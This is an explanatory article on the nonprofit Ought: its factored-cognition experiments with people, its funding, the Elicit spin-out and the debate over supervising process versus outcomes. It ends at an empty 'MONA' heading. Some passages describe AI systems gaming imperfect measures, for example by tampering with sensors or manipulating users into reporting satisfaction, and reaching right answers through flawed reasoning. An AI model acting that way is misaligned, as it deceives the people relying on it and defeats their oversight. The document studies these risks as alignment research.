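# Ought: factored cognition, process supervision and the spin-out of Elicit

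## What Ought set out to do, and who paid for it

Ought, a small San Francisco nonprofit, studied how to delegate hard thinking to people or machines when nobody can quickly check the answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded it and later led it with Jungwon Byun. Ought ran experiments in which people solved problems in small isolated steps, and it argued that developers should supervise an AI system's reasoning as well as its results. It also built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool and became a research assistant. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, that most of its staff had moved there, and that the nonprofit would do very little for the next few years.

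Machine learning works best where people can measure success easily and soon, because engineers improve a model by repeatedly scoring its output and adjusting it to raise the score. The method suits chess, where each game produces a result, and ad ranking, where engineers can count clicks. In its October 2019 progress update, Ought pointed out that many important questions lack such quick, easy measures. It may take decades to tell whether a climate policy was a good one. Long-range forecasts have the same problem, as does much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want.

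Ought worried both that AI would be slow to help with such questions and that developers without a good measure would tend to use a poor one that was easy to collect. It gave retweets and video views as examples when it announced a round of donations in February 2020. A system trained on them learns to produce what appeals to people, which may have little to do with what is good. Ought therefore treated its problem as one of delegation. Suppose an expert, human or machine, cares only about the reward. How can a client who knows less than the expert, and who can't judge the whole answer, set the reward so that the expert does best by being helpful?

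### Factored cognition

Ought's candidate solution was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard thinking task into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. When Ought described the project in July 2018, it presented it as an open question whether workers "who don't know the big picture" could answer difficult questions this way.

The October 2019 update has a small example. *Paedophryne amauensis* is a frog from New Guinea, one of the smallest vertebrates known. How many cells are in an adult? Hardly anyone knows, but the question splits into two easier ones and a rule for combining the answers:

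number of cells = volume of the frog ÷ volume of one of its cells

Ought calls a particular way of splitting a task and combining the results a decomposition. One person can estimate the volume of a cell without knowing that somebody wants a count, and another can do the division without knowing any biology. Each piece can also be split again (the volume of a cell into its diameter and the formula for a sphere, for example), so a harder question becomes a tree of subquestions.

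Even in this toy case, the split needs checking as much as the answers do. The formula assumes that cells of one size fill the frog completely. And if the helper who estimates cell volume is off by a factor of ten, the final count will be too, and the person doing the division can't tell from the two numbers alone.

Ought had collected the frog question and others like it to teach GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, to split such questions into steps by itself. On questions held back from training, the model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, which Ought called weak initial evidence that the approach was promising. Current models routinely make estimates of this sort, so the figure is now only of historical interest.

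### Why test it on people

Much of the interest in factored cognition came from iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had proposed. A person receives a hard question and can ask several copies of a model subquestions. The person should then give a better answer than the person or the model would alone. Developers train the model to imitate that joint answer in a single step. The improved model replaces the old helpers, and the cycle repeats. If the person asks *k* subquestions each time, then after *n* rounds the model stands in for a tree of subquestions *n* levels deep, with roughly *k*ⁿ small steps, though nobody has to work through the whole tree.

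The approach is attractive for safety because no round requires a person to judge an answer far beyond them. The risk is that hard questions may not break into steps small enough for one person. If some kinds of thinking need one mind to hold everything at once, more rounds won't help. Imitation is also imperfect, and its errors could add up from round to round. Factored cognition isolates the question of whether problems can be broken up this way, and researchers can test it without AI by putting people where the copies of the model would go. Ought also had a practical reason to use people in 2019, because it thought the models of the day weren't good enough at open-ended reasoning to take part.

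Christiano made a fuller case for Ought in July 2019, calling it "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", which Ought quoted to its readers. By then Ought had moved from factored generation, which splits up the work of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging someone else's answer. He argued that training makes a model better at whatever its developers measure, so in the best case the trained model behaves like a human expert whose pay depends on that measure. On this view, finding incentives that get human experts to reveal what they know is practice for finding the ones to build into a machine. He wanted the experiments to work at scale before models were capable enough to take part, to leave time to revise or drop the scheme while mistakes would still do little harm.

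He thought the work was worth doing even if he was wrong about alignment. He noted that it is easier to get someone to run a conference that attendees rate highly than one that helps attendees figure out how to get what they want. A better understanding of delegation would help with that too.

Christiano himself put a limit on the analogy. His best case sets aside the possibility that a model picks up a goal of its own during training instead of simply pursuing a high score, and experiments with paid participants can reveal little about this. A failure with people is also hard to interpret. A way of dividing a task that exhausts people might suit software that can run thousands of copies without tiring, so a poor result would be weaker evidence against the method than it might seem.

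### Founding and people

In its tax returns, available at Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc*, Ought gave 2016 as its year of formation and Delaware as its legal home. Accounts of Ought give 2017 or 2018 as its founding year, probably because it reported no contributions before March 2017, and the tax authorities approved its charitable status and its first large grant arrived only in 2018.

Stuhlmüller came from Stanford's Computation and Cognition Lab, according to *Ought — General Support (2018)* by Open Philanthropy, which became Ought's main early funder. For the year to February 2018, the filings in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* list a three-person board of Stuhlmüller, Christiano and Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who worked with Ought. Stuhlmüller was also the corporation's sole member, which gave him the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, according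 to Civic Intelligence.

In its first years, the lab ran a second project alongside factored cognition. Stuhlmüller worked with Evans and others at Oxford to try to predict people's slow judgments from their quick ones. The team asked online participants how likely various political claims and numerical estimates were to be true, then asked again after giving them more time. It used the answers to train the kind of algorithms found in recommendation systems. This was a small version of the feedback problem, because considered judgments are more useful than hasty ones but take so much longer to collect that a model must learn mostly from the hasty ones. Two of the researchers then tried making the predictions by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which was some evidence that the algorithms had not missed a pattern people could easily see. Ought reported that the work had taken about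 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time "for relatively little scientific gain", and put it on hold.

Hiring went slowly too. By July 2018 Ought had considered 117 people for its open roles without hiring any full time, and relied on contractors and one part-time employee. It wasn't looking for donations, because talent was scarcer than money. Jungwon Byun joined as chief operating officer in June 2019 and took over finance, legal matters, recruiting and running experiments. Later tax filings call her a cofounder. Stuhlmüller remained in charge until August 2023, when Evans became chief executive of the remaining nonprofit.

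### Open Philanthropy's three grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, which other bodies, chiefly the foundation Good Ventures, then pay. In May 2018 it recommended $525,000 for Ought, which together with a separate gift from Christiano was enough to hire up to three people. It considered research on deliberation and amplification important and neglected. It thought Stuhlmüller's plan was flexible and that he was ready to change course if problems came up. It also saw what it called minor indications that Ought was well run, including a tie to the Stanford professor Noah Goodman and a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. Its other reason was that "Paul Christiano is excited by Ought's plan and work, and we trust his judgement."

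Christiano had close ties to the work he endorsed. He had devised the scheme that made the research look important, he advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and he was giving Ought his own money. The write-up discloses the advisory role and the gift, but not his seat on Ought's board, which he held before the grant, according to tax filings. In a field this small, the person best able to judge the work was perhaps bound to be close to it. Still, his endorsement, his donation and the Open Philanthropy grant should not count as three independent judgments of Ought's work.

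Open Philanthropy also set out what would justify more funding. Ought might want it to hire more people while keeping reasonable reserves, or to sustain a four-person team after two to two and a half years. In either case, Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, expected to lean strongly toward renewal if the research impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. Other measures of success mattered less, and academic papers would be a bonus.

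Open Philanthropy renewed its support after eighteen months, granting Ought $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019. *Ought — General Support (2020)*, which covers all three grants, gives little reason for this one beyond the relevance of factored cognition to alignment. Open Philanthropy gave a further $1,593,333 in January 2020. This time a committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons. The argument it published in 2018 therefore had to support the whole $3,118,333. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether the research had come to look impressive since then. A month before the November grant, Ought had written that it hadn't yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably, even in its own reading tests.

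Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the last grant at $1,333,333, which is $260,000 less than the full amount. Ought wrote in its February 2020 announcement that $260,000 of Open Philanthropy's money came through a partnership with Effective Giving, a philanthropic advisory group, and Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Good Ventures evidently listed only the part it paid.

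### The other donors

That announcement covered $3.8 million. Open Philanthropy's two latest grants supplied $2,593,333 and Christiano gave $900,000, together 92% of the total. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $150,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $100,000, and a group of smaller donors $40,559. Ought described its backers as taking a "hits-based" approach, meaning they accept many failures in exchange for a few large successes. That approach may best explain a renewal despite such thin results.

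The tax filings show how the money came and went. The figures are those that ProPublica extracted from them.

| Year ending February | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $118,275 | $82,477 | $35,719 |
| 2019 | $809,500 | $546,024 | $292,751 |
| 2020 | $4,745,714 | $1,183,867 | $3,835,849 |
| 2021 | $1,775,188 | $1,174,218 | $4,425,979 |
| 2022 | $766,287 | $1,559,266 | $3,767,971 |
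| 2023 | $5,002,325 | $3,124,620 | $5,706,738 |
| 2024 | $1,360,613 | $2,409,810 | $1,956,145 |

Smaller sums came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given nearly $800,000 in total by July 2022, and Effective Altruism Funds, which had given $60,000, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Ought*. In July 2023, two months before Ought announced the sale, the Future of Life Institute published a recommendation of $358,000 for general support in *Ought, Inc* (2023).

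### The FTX money

The largest gift to Ought seems to have come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The EA Forum entry recorded in July 2022, citing the fund's list of grants, that Ought had received $5 million from it, more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined.

The public filings don't name donors, but they are strong evidence that the $5 million grant was paid. Contributions for the year to February 2023 came to $5,002,325, which would leave $2,325 from everyone else. That figure alone isn't proof, because a promised grant can also count as income. But the balance sheet at Civic Intelligence lists no unpaid pledges, and cash and savings rose from $3.9 million to $5.9 million in a year when Ought spent $3.1 million, more than a third of it on information technology. Roughly $5.1 million in cash must therefore have come in.

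FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the managers of its estate tried to recover its donations. According to the post *FTX Examiner Report*, they worked through a list of over 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and collected about $70 million without going to court. They concluded that recovery would cost more than it brought in only for the smallest gifts. The $5 million given to Ought was not among those, so the estate probably at least approached Ought. Another recipient, the charity evaluator GiveWell, had directed $1.5 million of FTX money to other charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the fund that had passed the money on each repay half, less costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024.

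It is unclear whether Ought repaid anything. Its net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year to February 2024, but its operating loss accounts for only $0.25 million of that. The other $3.5 million wasn't recorded in the year's expenses. A settlement with the estate could explain it, but so could a transfer to the new company, which took over the staff and the product in the same year. The summary figures don't distinguish between the two. The deadline for new claims has since passed, at least for recipients in the United States, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

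## Experiments in splitting up reasoning among people

Ought began with factored generation. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. They worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the US college entrance exam, in a web app called Mosaic, which gave each question its own workspace. A participant saw one workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds, and could either answer the question or write subquestions for others. Once the subquestions had answers, the original question came up again for someone to finish.

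Ought reported in December 2018 that a question one person could answer in five or ten minutes took at least an hour or two this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. The 90-second limit forced people to work in small pieces, but it also made them frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on how much each person could read and write (400 characters, for example). It also added "oracles", people with the full background and unlimited time, to answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition could work. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hard part.

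### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation. It illustrated the difference from factored generation with a question about the nouns in a sentence. Participants have to list all the nouns in factored generation, but in factored evaluation they only have to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

Ought gave four reasons for the change. One came from its experiments, where any interesting task needed an enormous tree of subquestions. Ought could shrink the tree by having expert oracles answer whole branches, and it could find the branches worth expanding by rewarding adversaries for finding places where decomposition failed. But a setup in which experts supplied answers and adversaries attacked them was already close to factored evaluation.

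The other reasons were more general. Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of small steps. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Finally, training needs evaluation to determine which of a model's imperfect attempts is better when it can't copy a demonstration exactly.

### The music-review game

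Ought built its 2019 experiments around a game using album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts with access to the full text each offered an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to persuade the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert could misquote the review or misstate where a quotation appeared, so the judge had some reliable evidence.

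Each question started a new game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge chose between their answers under the same rules, asking further questions if necessary. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything. If every judge used all six questions, there would be 6³ = 216 games three levels below the first.

By October 2019 more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on the experiments, and the honest expert still didn't win reliably. Ought had expected good ways of questioning to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the players' tactics depended on the particular rules or on the habits of Pitchfork reviewers, so they were unlikely to help with other questions. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic, needed to work steadily on strategies. A simple mistake, such as one misreading, could also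 let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to give the same subtask to several people and have them vote.

Here too, the trees grew too large to manage. In what Ought called an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the top-level question still had no answer. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agreed to explore a single path and defer to each other's answers elsewhere. Games could then finish, but most of the tree went unchecked.

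### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's staff then took over designing strategies and simplified the task. The next experiment resembled an idea from the music game, which was to ask the experts for a complete argument up front, in a standard format, and then check it. Ought published the experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert then built a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. The expert also built trees for false claims, so they sometimes had to argue for something the review didn't support. A second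 expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which could only be quotations.

The judges never saw the review or the whole tree. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true given that evidence. Ought compared three depths of tree. At depth 0 judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they saw quotations bearing directly on it, and at depth 2 the tree had subclaims between the claim and the quotations. A depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps on average.

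Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. This rule suits a client who cares most about not accepting falsehoods, as Ought did, but it makes true claims more likely to be rejected. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a true claim with four steps has only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being accepted.

At least four people judged each step. Ought ranked their estimates and passed the step if the number at a chosen percentile exceeded a threshold. Suppose four judges put a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the threshold is 23%. The step fails if Ought uses the 25th percentile, which is 17.5%, but passes if it uses the median, which is 25%. A low percentile effectively lets the most skeptical judges reject a step.

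### The results and how far to trust them

Ought made 51 trees and analyzed the 49 with enough judgments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The judges gave 2,722 estimates across the three depths. The claims alone were not enough to tell which were true. At depth 0 the median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to guess, they got 20 of the 51 right.

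For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that the method accepts) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
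| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

At depth 2 the method accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, and rejected 14 true claims and 24 false ones:

- precision = 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91
- recall = 10 ÷ 24 = 0.42
- accuracy = (10 + 24) ÷ 49 = 0.69

Answering "false" every time would have been right for 25 of the 49 claims, or 51%. The judges were right about 34. They accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

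Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, which can make results look better than they are. At depth 0, the judges had no evidence at all, yet the chosen setting has perfect precision because it accepts just two claims and both happen to be true. The depth-2 result would be impressive if Ought had fixed the setting beforehand, since 11 claims drawn at random from the 49 would include ten or more true ones only about twice in a thousand tries. But anyone who tries enough settings will find some that look good by luck. The usual remedy is to choose the setting on some of the trees and test it on the rest. Ought had set a threshold in advance, but found it unhelpful because the experiment had changed too much since the work the threshold came from. It recommended fixing more of the design beforehand next time.

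Ought also published a comparison of three settings on the same judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The settings in the lower two rows beat the policy of always answering "false" by only four claims and two claims, and about 40% of the claims they accept are false. Good settings were sparse across the whole range. The best ones use the 1st percentile, which is nearly the lowest estimate anyone gave, and the number of judges varied from step to step. A step with more judges was more likely to have a very doubtful one, so whether a claim was accepted depended partly on how many judges it happened to get.

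Some stronger evidence suggests that the judges noticed real weaknesses. Using the 25th percentile throughout, nine of the trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the trees for true claims. But the experiment didn't show that deeper trees work better, as they must if factored cognition is to handle hard questions. Accuracy was only four percentage points higher at depth 2 than at depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges could read more text. The two figures also cover slightly different sets of trees, since Ought's published counts add up to 51 at depth 1 and 49 at depth 2.

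### When a quotation misleads

Ought reviewed the errors it got with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. One false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look likely. The reviewer actually meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. Reviews could be up to 5,000 characters long, and a judge saw at most 200 characters of rebuttal.

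Ought described the general pattern in terms of probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text, then in many cases

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A judge can estimate the probability given *q* perfectly and still help a false claim get accepted. More careful judges wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from how the task was split.

In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, they had overlooked that part of the claim had no support. A rebuttal made only of quotations can't point this out, because there is no passage to quote, so Ought suggested letting rebutters make claims of their own. True claims sometimes failed because a review praised a film through a whole paragraph of description without saying in any single sentence that it was good. Ought expected larger trees to help with this but hadn't tried them.

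### Programming in relay

Critics most often cite an earlier experiment. From September to November 2018, volunteer programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who hadn't seen the work. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had the original idea. Ben Goldhaber led the project and wrote the software, with input from Owain Evans and the Ought team. Ought listed the project among its own experiments in 2018, and Goldhaber and Evans published the full account, *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), almost two years later.

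The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one problem without finding a bug in a single line of code. A player recalled opening ten-page documents that had no clear next step, and sometimes using the whole turn to read. Turns went better when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The 10% probably makes the method look worse than it is. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem like these. The volunteers put in a total of 48 hours, or only 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems got no more than five turns. Some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and there was no comparison group of people working by themselves. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient.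 Goldhaber later added that he didn't think much could be concluded about the larger scientific question.

Relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because players could see the original problem and everyone's notes and did not have to divide the work into independent pieces. Goldhaber and Evans acknowledged that their setup would be less relevant if tree-structured decomposition turned out to matter.

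### Do the failures count against the idea?

In August 2022, in a deliberately one-sided post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked at a company could have predicted the relay result. He compared the tree of helpers in iterated amplification to an infinite bureaucracy. In his view, real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are trying to help, because coordination is scarce and it is hard to divide a problem so that each piece makes sense by itself. He granted that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But he argued that solving alignment this way requires solving every subproblem, and the effort could fail if there were a single one that people couldn't split without losing a crucial consideration.

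Wentworth based his account of the relay on a participant who said people kept repeating work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account, but Goldhaber and Evans describe at least one problem where players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer. So Wentworth's argument depends much more on his view of companies than on Ought's data.

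Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, questioned the comparison with companies. Economists usually explain waste in organizations by their members' different interests, and copies of one model needn't have different interests. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, added that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on that way of cooperating, proponents should make it more central and test it on people.

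Shah also disputed what the experiments could show. Before anyone had played relay, he had predicted that one of the harder problems would take over fifty times as long as he would need alone, so the poor result didn't change his mind about factored cognition. As he remembered it, Ought had sought out the hardest cases. Success on those would have helped build an argument for safety, but failure by a small group of people would not show that a vastly larger tree of machines must fail too.

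The logic is sound, but it applies to only part of what Ought did. Ought did concentrate on the difficult branches by using oracles for the less informative ones. But SAT questions and four-step arguments about film reviews are not especially hard, and in 2018 Ought said its initial goal was to get "simple" problems to work reliably. For the film reviews, it told its experts to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Excessive ambition can't explain the difficulties there, although poor design might. Choosing tests that can't count against an idea when they fail also has a drawback, because a run of failures then gives no guidance on whether to continue.

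Around 2023, Wei Dai commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). He asked whether the film-review results were the last, since they weren't very conclusive and Ought had talked of doing more. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind.

Ought had already given part of an answer in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. Choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism, and when an experiment failed, the staff often couldn't tell which had caused the failure. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use. Ought had ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to forecasting. In October 2020, its *Judgmental forecasting today* still counted factored cognition and factored evaluation among "yet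 unproven approaches".

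## Supervising the reasoning instead of the result

By 2022, language models could do some of the small steps that Ought had once given to people. In April of that year, Stuhlmüller and Byun explained in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* why they wanted to build AI systems out of such steps. They said the post contained almost no new ideas, and that Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind, deserved most of the credit for any it did contain.

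### The 2022 argument

Outcome supervision means judging and training a system by its final results, while process supervision means doing so by its individual reasoning steps, which people must therefore be able to understand. People already rely on process when they can't learn from repeated trials. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

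Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most systems to fall somewhere between the two ends. They gave the example of a system that answers questions:

- **Outcome-based:** developers train a neural network to turn questions into answers, and adjust everything inside it according to how good the answers are.
- **Process-based:** developers train separate networks to turn a question into web searches, to pick relevant extracts from what comes back, and to condense a long answer into a short one. Each network learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own job.
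- **In between:** developers keep the separate networks, but the one that writes searches learns whatever searches lead to highly rated final answers. OpenAI's WebGPT worked this way.

A system with separate parts isn't necessarily process-based. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. But DeepMind trained all three together to maximize reward, so the apparent world model need not represent anything a person would recognize.

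Ought made two claims for process supervision. The first was that it helps with tasks whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as 30-year forecasts. Developers don't have to wait for the result if they can break the task into short steps that people can judge now. This claim depends on factored cognition. Ought called reducing long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones "the fundamental problem to solve", and its experiments with people had not solved it.

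The other claim was that supervising the reasoning is safer. If developers keep optimizing a capable system on an imperfect measure of results, the system will eventually raise its score in whatever way is easiest, which might include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. But if people have good reason to think that each part of the system does its job well, they don't need the measure, so the system has nothing to game. Ought called this "safety by construction".

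Stuhlmüller and Byun doubted that process supervision would win by default. Developers can take almost any system made of sensible parts and train all the parts together to improve a measure of overall performance. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could resist this by having one component reject changes that made the others harder to understand, but it admitted that this would be much harder to achieve. A reader asked why the people running such a system would keep that rule under strong pressure to improve its results, and the post has no good answer.

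Another reader questioned whether process-based systems are easier to make safe. The reader argued that a program with thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a network trained for a known purpose, so scarce human attention might be better spent on specifying the result. That seems right for tasks whose result can be specified, but it helps less with a 30-year forecast.

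### Building programs out of small steps

Ought's earlier attempts to automate decomposition had worked poorly. In 2019 it used GPT-2 in a system for Complex Web Questions, a dataset with questions such as which role in *Finding Nemo* went to the actress who had played Martha Alston. The system split each question into subquestions, looked them up on Google and combined the answers. Ought reported that the system got about 30% of the questions right. Even the 15% match with human steps on the estimation questions came only after Ought had put the data into a rigid format.

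By 2023 Ought had better models and a more modest method, in which human developers designed the steps. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) describes how the team wrote a simple program that called a language model several times. They then found the failing step, improved it and tried again. They tested the method on three tasks from Elicit, Ought's research assistant.

One task was to read a report of a randomized trial and say whether the researchers had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The developers began with the two-step program that Elicit already used. A small model called monoT5 ranked the report's paragraphs by relevance, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered from the top-ranked one. When the developers compared the program's answers with known correct ones, it was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 trials and described the placebo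 correctly in 25% of 20.

They then used the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool they had built, to look for the step at fault. As a program runs, ICE records its function calls, along with their prompts and settings, the model's replies and any intermediate values. A developer can view the calls as a tree or compare all the calls to one function in a table. All 14 trials that the program had misclassified used a placebo, and in each case the ranking step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly.

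So the developers replaced that step. The new program checked every paragraph separately and combined the answers. It also identified each group of participants in the trial and checked whether that group had received a placebo. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose to 98%. The ICE traces showed that almost all of the gain came from checking every paragraph rather than from the reasoning about groups. For descriptions, where the details were often scattered through the paper, the program ranked the paragraphs by comparing them in pairs and used several of the best to produce an answer. This raised accuracy from 25% to 65%.

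The developers also tried a simple search for keywords like "placebo" and "open-label". It got 94% on the yes-or-no question without any language model, but only 10% on descriptions.

### Three results, with the answers in hand

| Task | Test set | Elicit's two-step program | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 groups of participants | 53% | 70% |
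| Answering questions about language-processing papers (QASPER) | 100 questions | 38% | 69% |

The number of correct placebo descriptions rose from 5 to 13. These counts are small, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The adherence result looks weaker given that the papers gave no information on adherence for 79 of the 135 groups. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than the baseline.

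On adherence, better paragraph selection and worked examples helped more than splitting the work more finely. The developers first improved selection by keeping paragraphs for which the model was unlikely to reply that the answer wasn't there, which brought accuracy to 61%. Adding a step to recheck the chosen paragraphs together lowered it to 54%, as did adding a step to fill in missing context. Accuracy reached 70% when the developers showed the model worked examples of good answers. The same combination also did best on QASPER, a dataset they had mostly not used while designing it, which is fairly good evidence that it wasn't tuned to one kind of question.

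Reppert and colleagues said that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long texts. Current models can read whole papers at once, so much of that advantage is probably gone. The record of intermediate steps is still useful because it shows a developer where an answer went wrong.

The larger limitation is that the developers, in their own words, "always have access to the correct answer". They found faulty steps by starting from wrong final answers. But the 2022 argument is mainly about questions where nobody has the answer, and the developers would not have known which traces to open for those. In a sense, the programs were process-based, but the developers used outcomes to improve them. The paper also didn't compare process supervision with a system trained end to end on the same tasks, so it couldn't show which would perform better.

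### Right answers for the wrong reasons

DeepMind made the comparison between process and outcome supervision that Ought didn't. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate complete human solutions. Human raters then checked the steps behind a sample of correct answers.

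| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, best of 96 attempts chosen by a model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, best of 96 attempts chosen by a model trained on human judgments of steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision got the right answer nearly as often as process supervision and needed far less human input, a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But more of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The raters often disagreed, so the figures in the last column are rough. Still, imitating human solutions led to fewer reasoning errors than learning from final answers, whether the team counted errors flagged by either rater or only those flagged by both.

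One finding blurred the distinction between supervising reasoning and supervising results. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Checking the steps was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. The team warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. The team recommended outcome feedback where outcomes can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere, which is close to Ought's position.

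### Is each step just another outcome?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, raised a more basic objection. Suppose an AI thinks, writes down a step, thinks again and writes down another. The written steps look like a process, but each is also the result of thinking that nobody has seen. Byrnes wrote that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game".

Byrnes, an alignment researcher, mainly discussed a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In that version, the AI can think for hours, cut off from the outside world, and then propose an action. People sometimes audit a proposal before anyone carries it out, and their verdict affects only the thinking that led to that proposal. Byrnes agreed that this would stop developers from unknowingly rewarding an AI for grabbing power, but he didn't think it would stop the AI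 from developing long-term goals of its own while learning to think well.

He also expected the method to reduce performance so much that the AI might achieve nothing significant. An AI designing an airplane, for example, might propose to email a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. This could be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the whole design can't tell it from thousands of similar proposals that lead nowhere. And since the AI's only goal is to pass the audit, it has no other reason to choose the useful proposal.

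Ought's version differs in aiming to keep each hidden piece of thinking small. Byrnes recognized this and set that version aside, but said that tight limits on hidden thinking would ease his worry about an AI's secret plans while making him doubt that it could do much useful work. The difficulty in his airplane example also applies to Ought, and judges faced it in the film-review experiment. Byrnes based his pessimism on a particular expectation about how future AI will learn, and warned that it might not carry over to systems built on language models.

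### MONA

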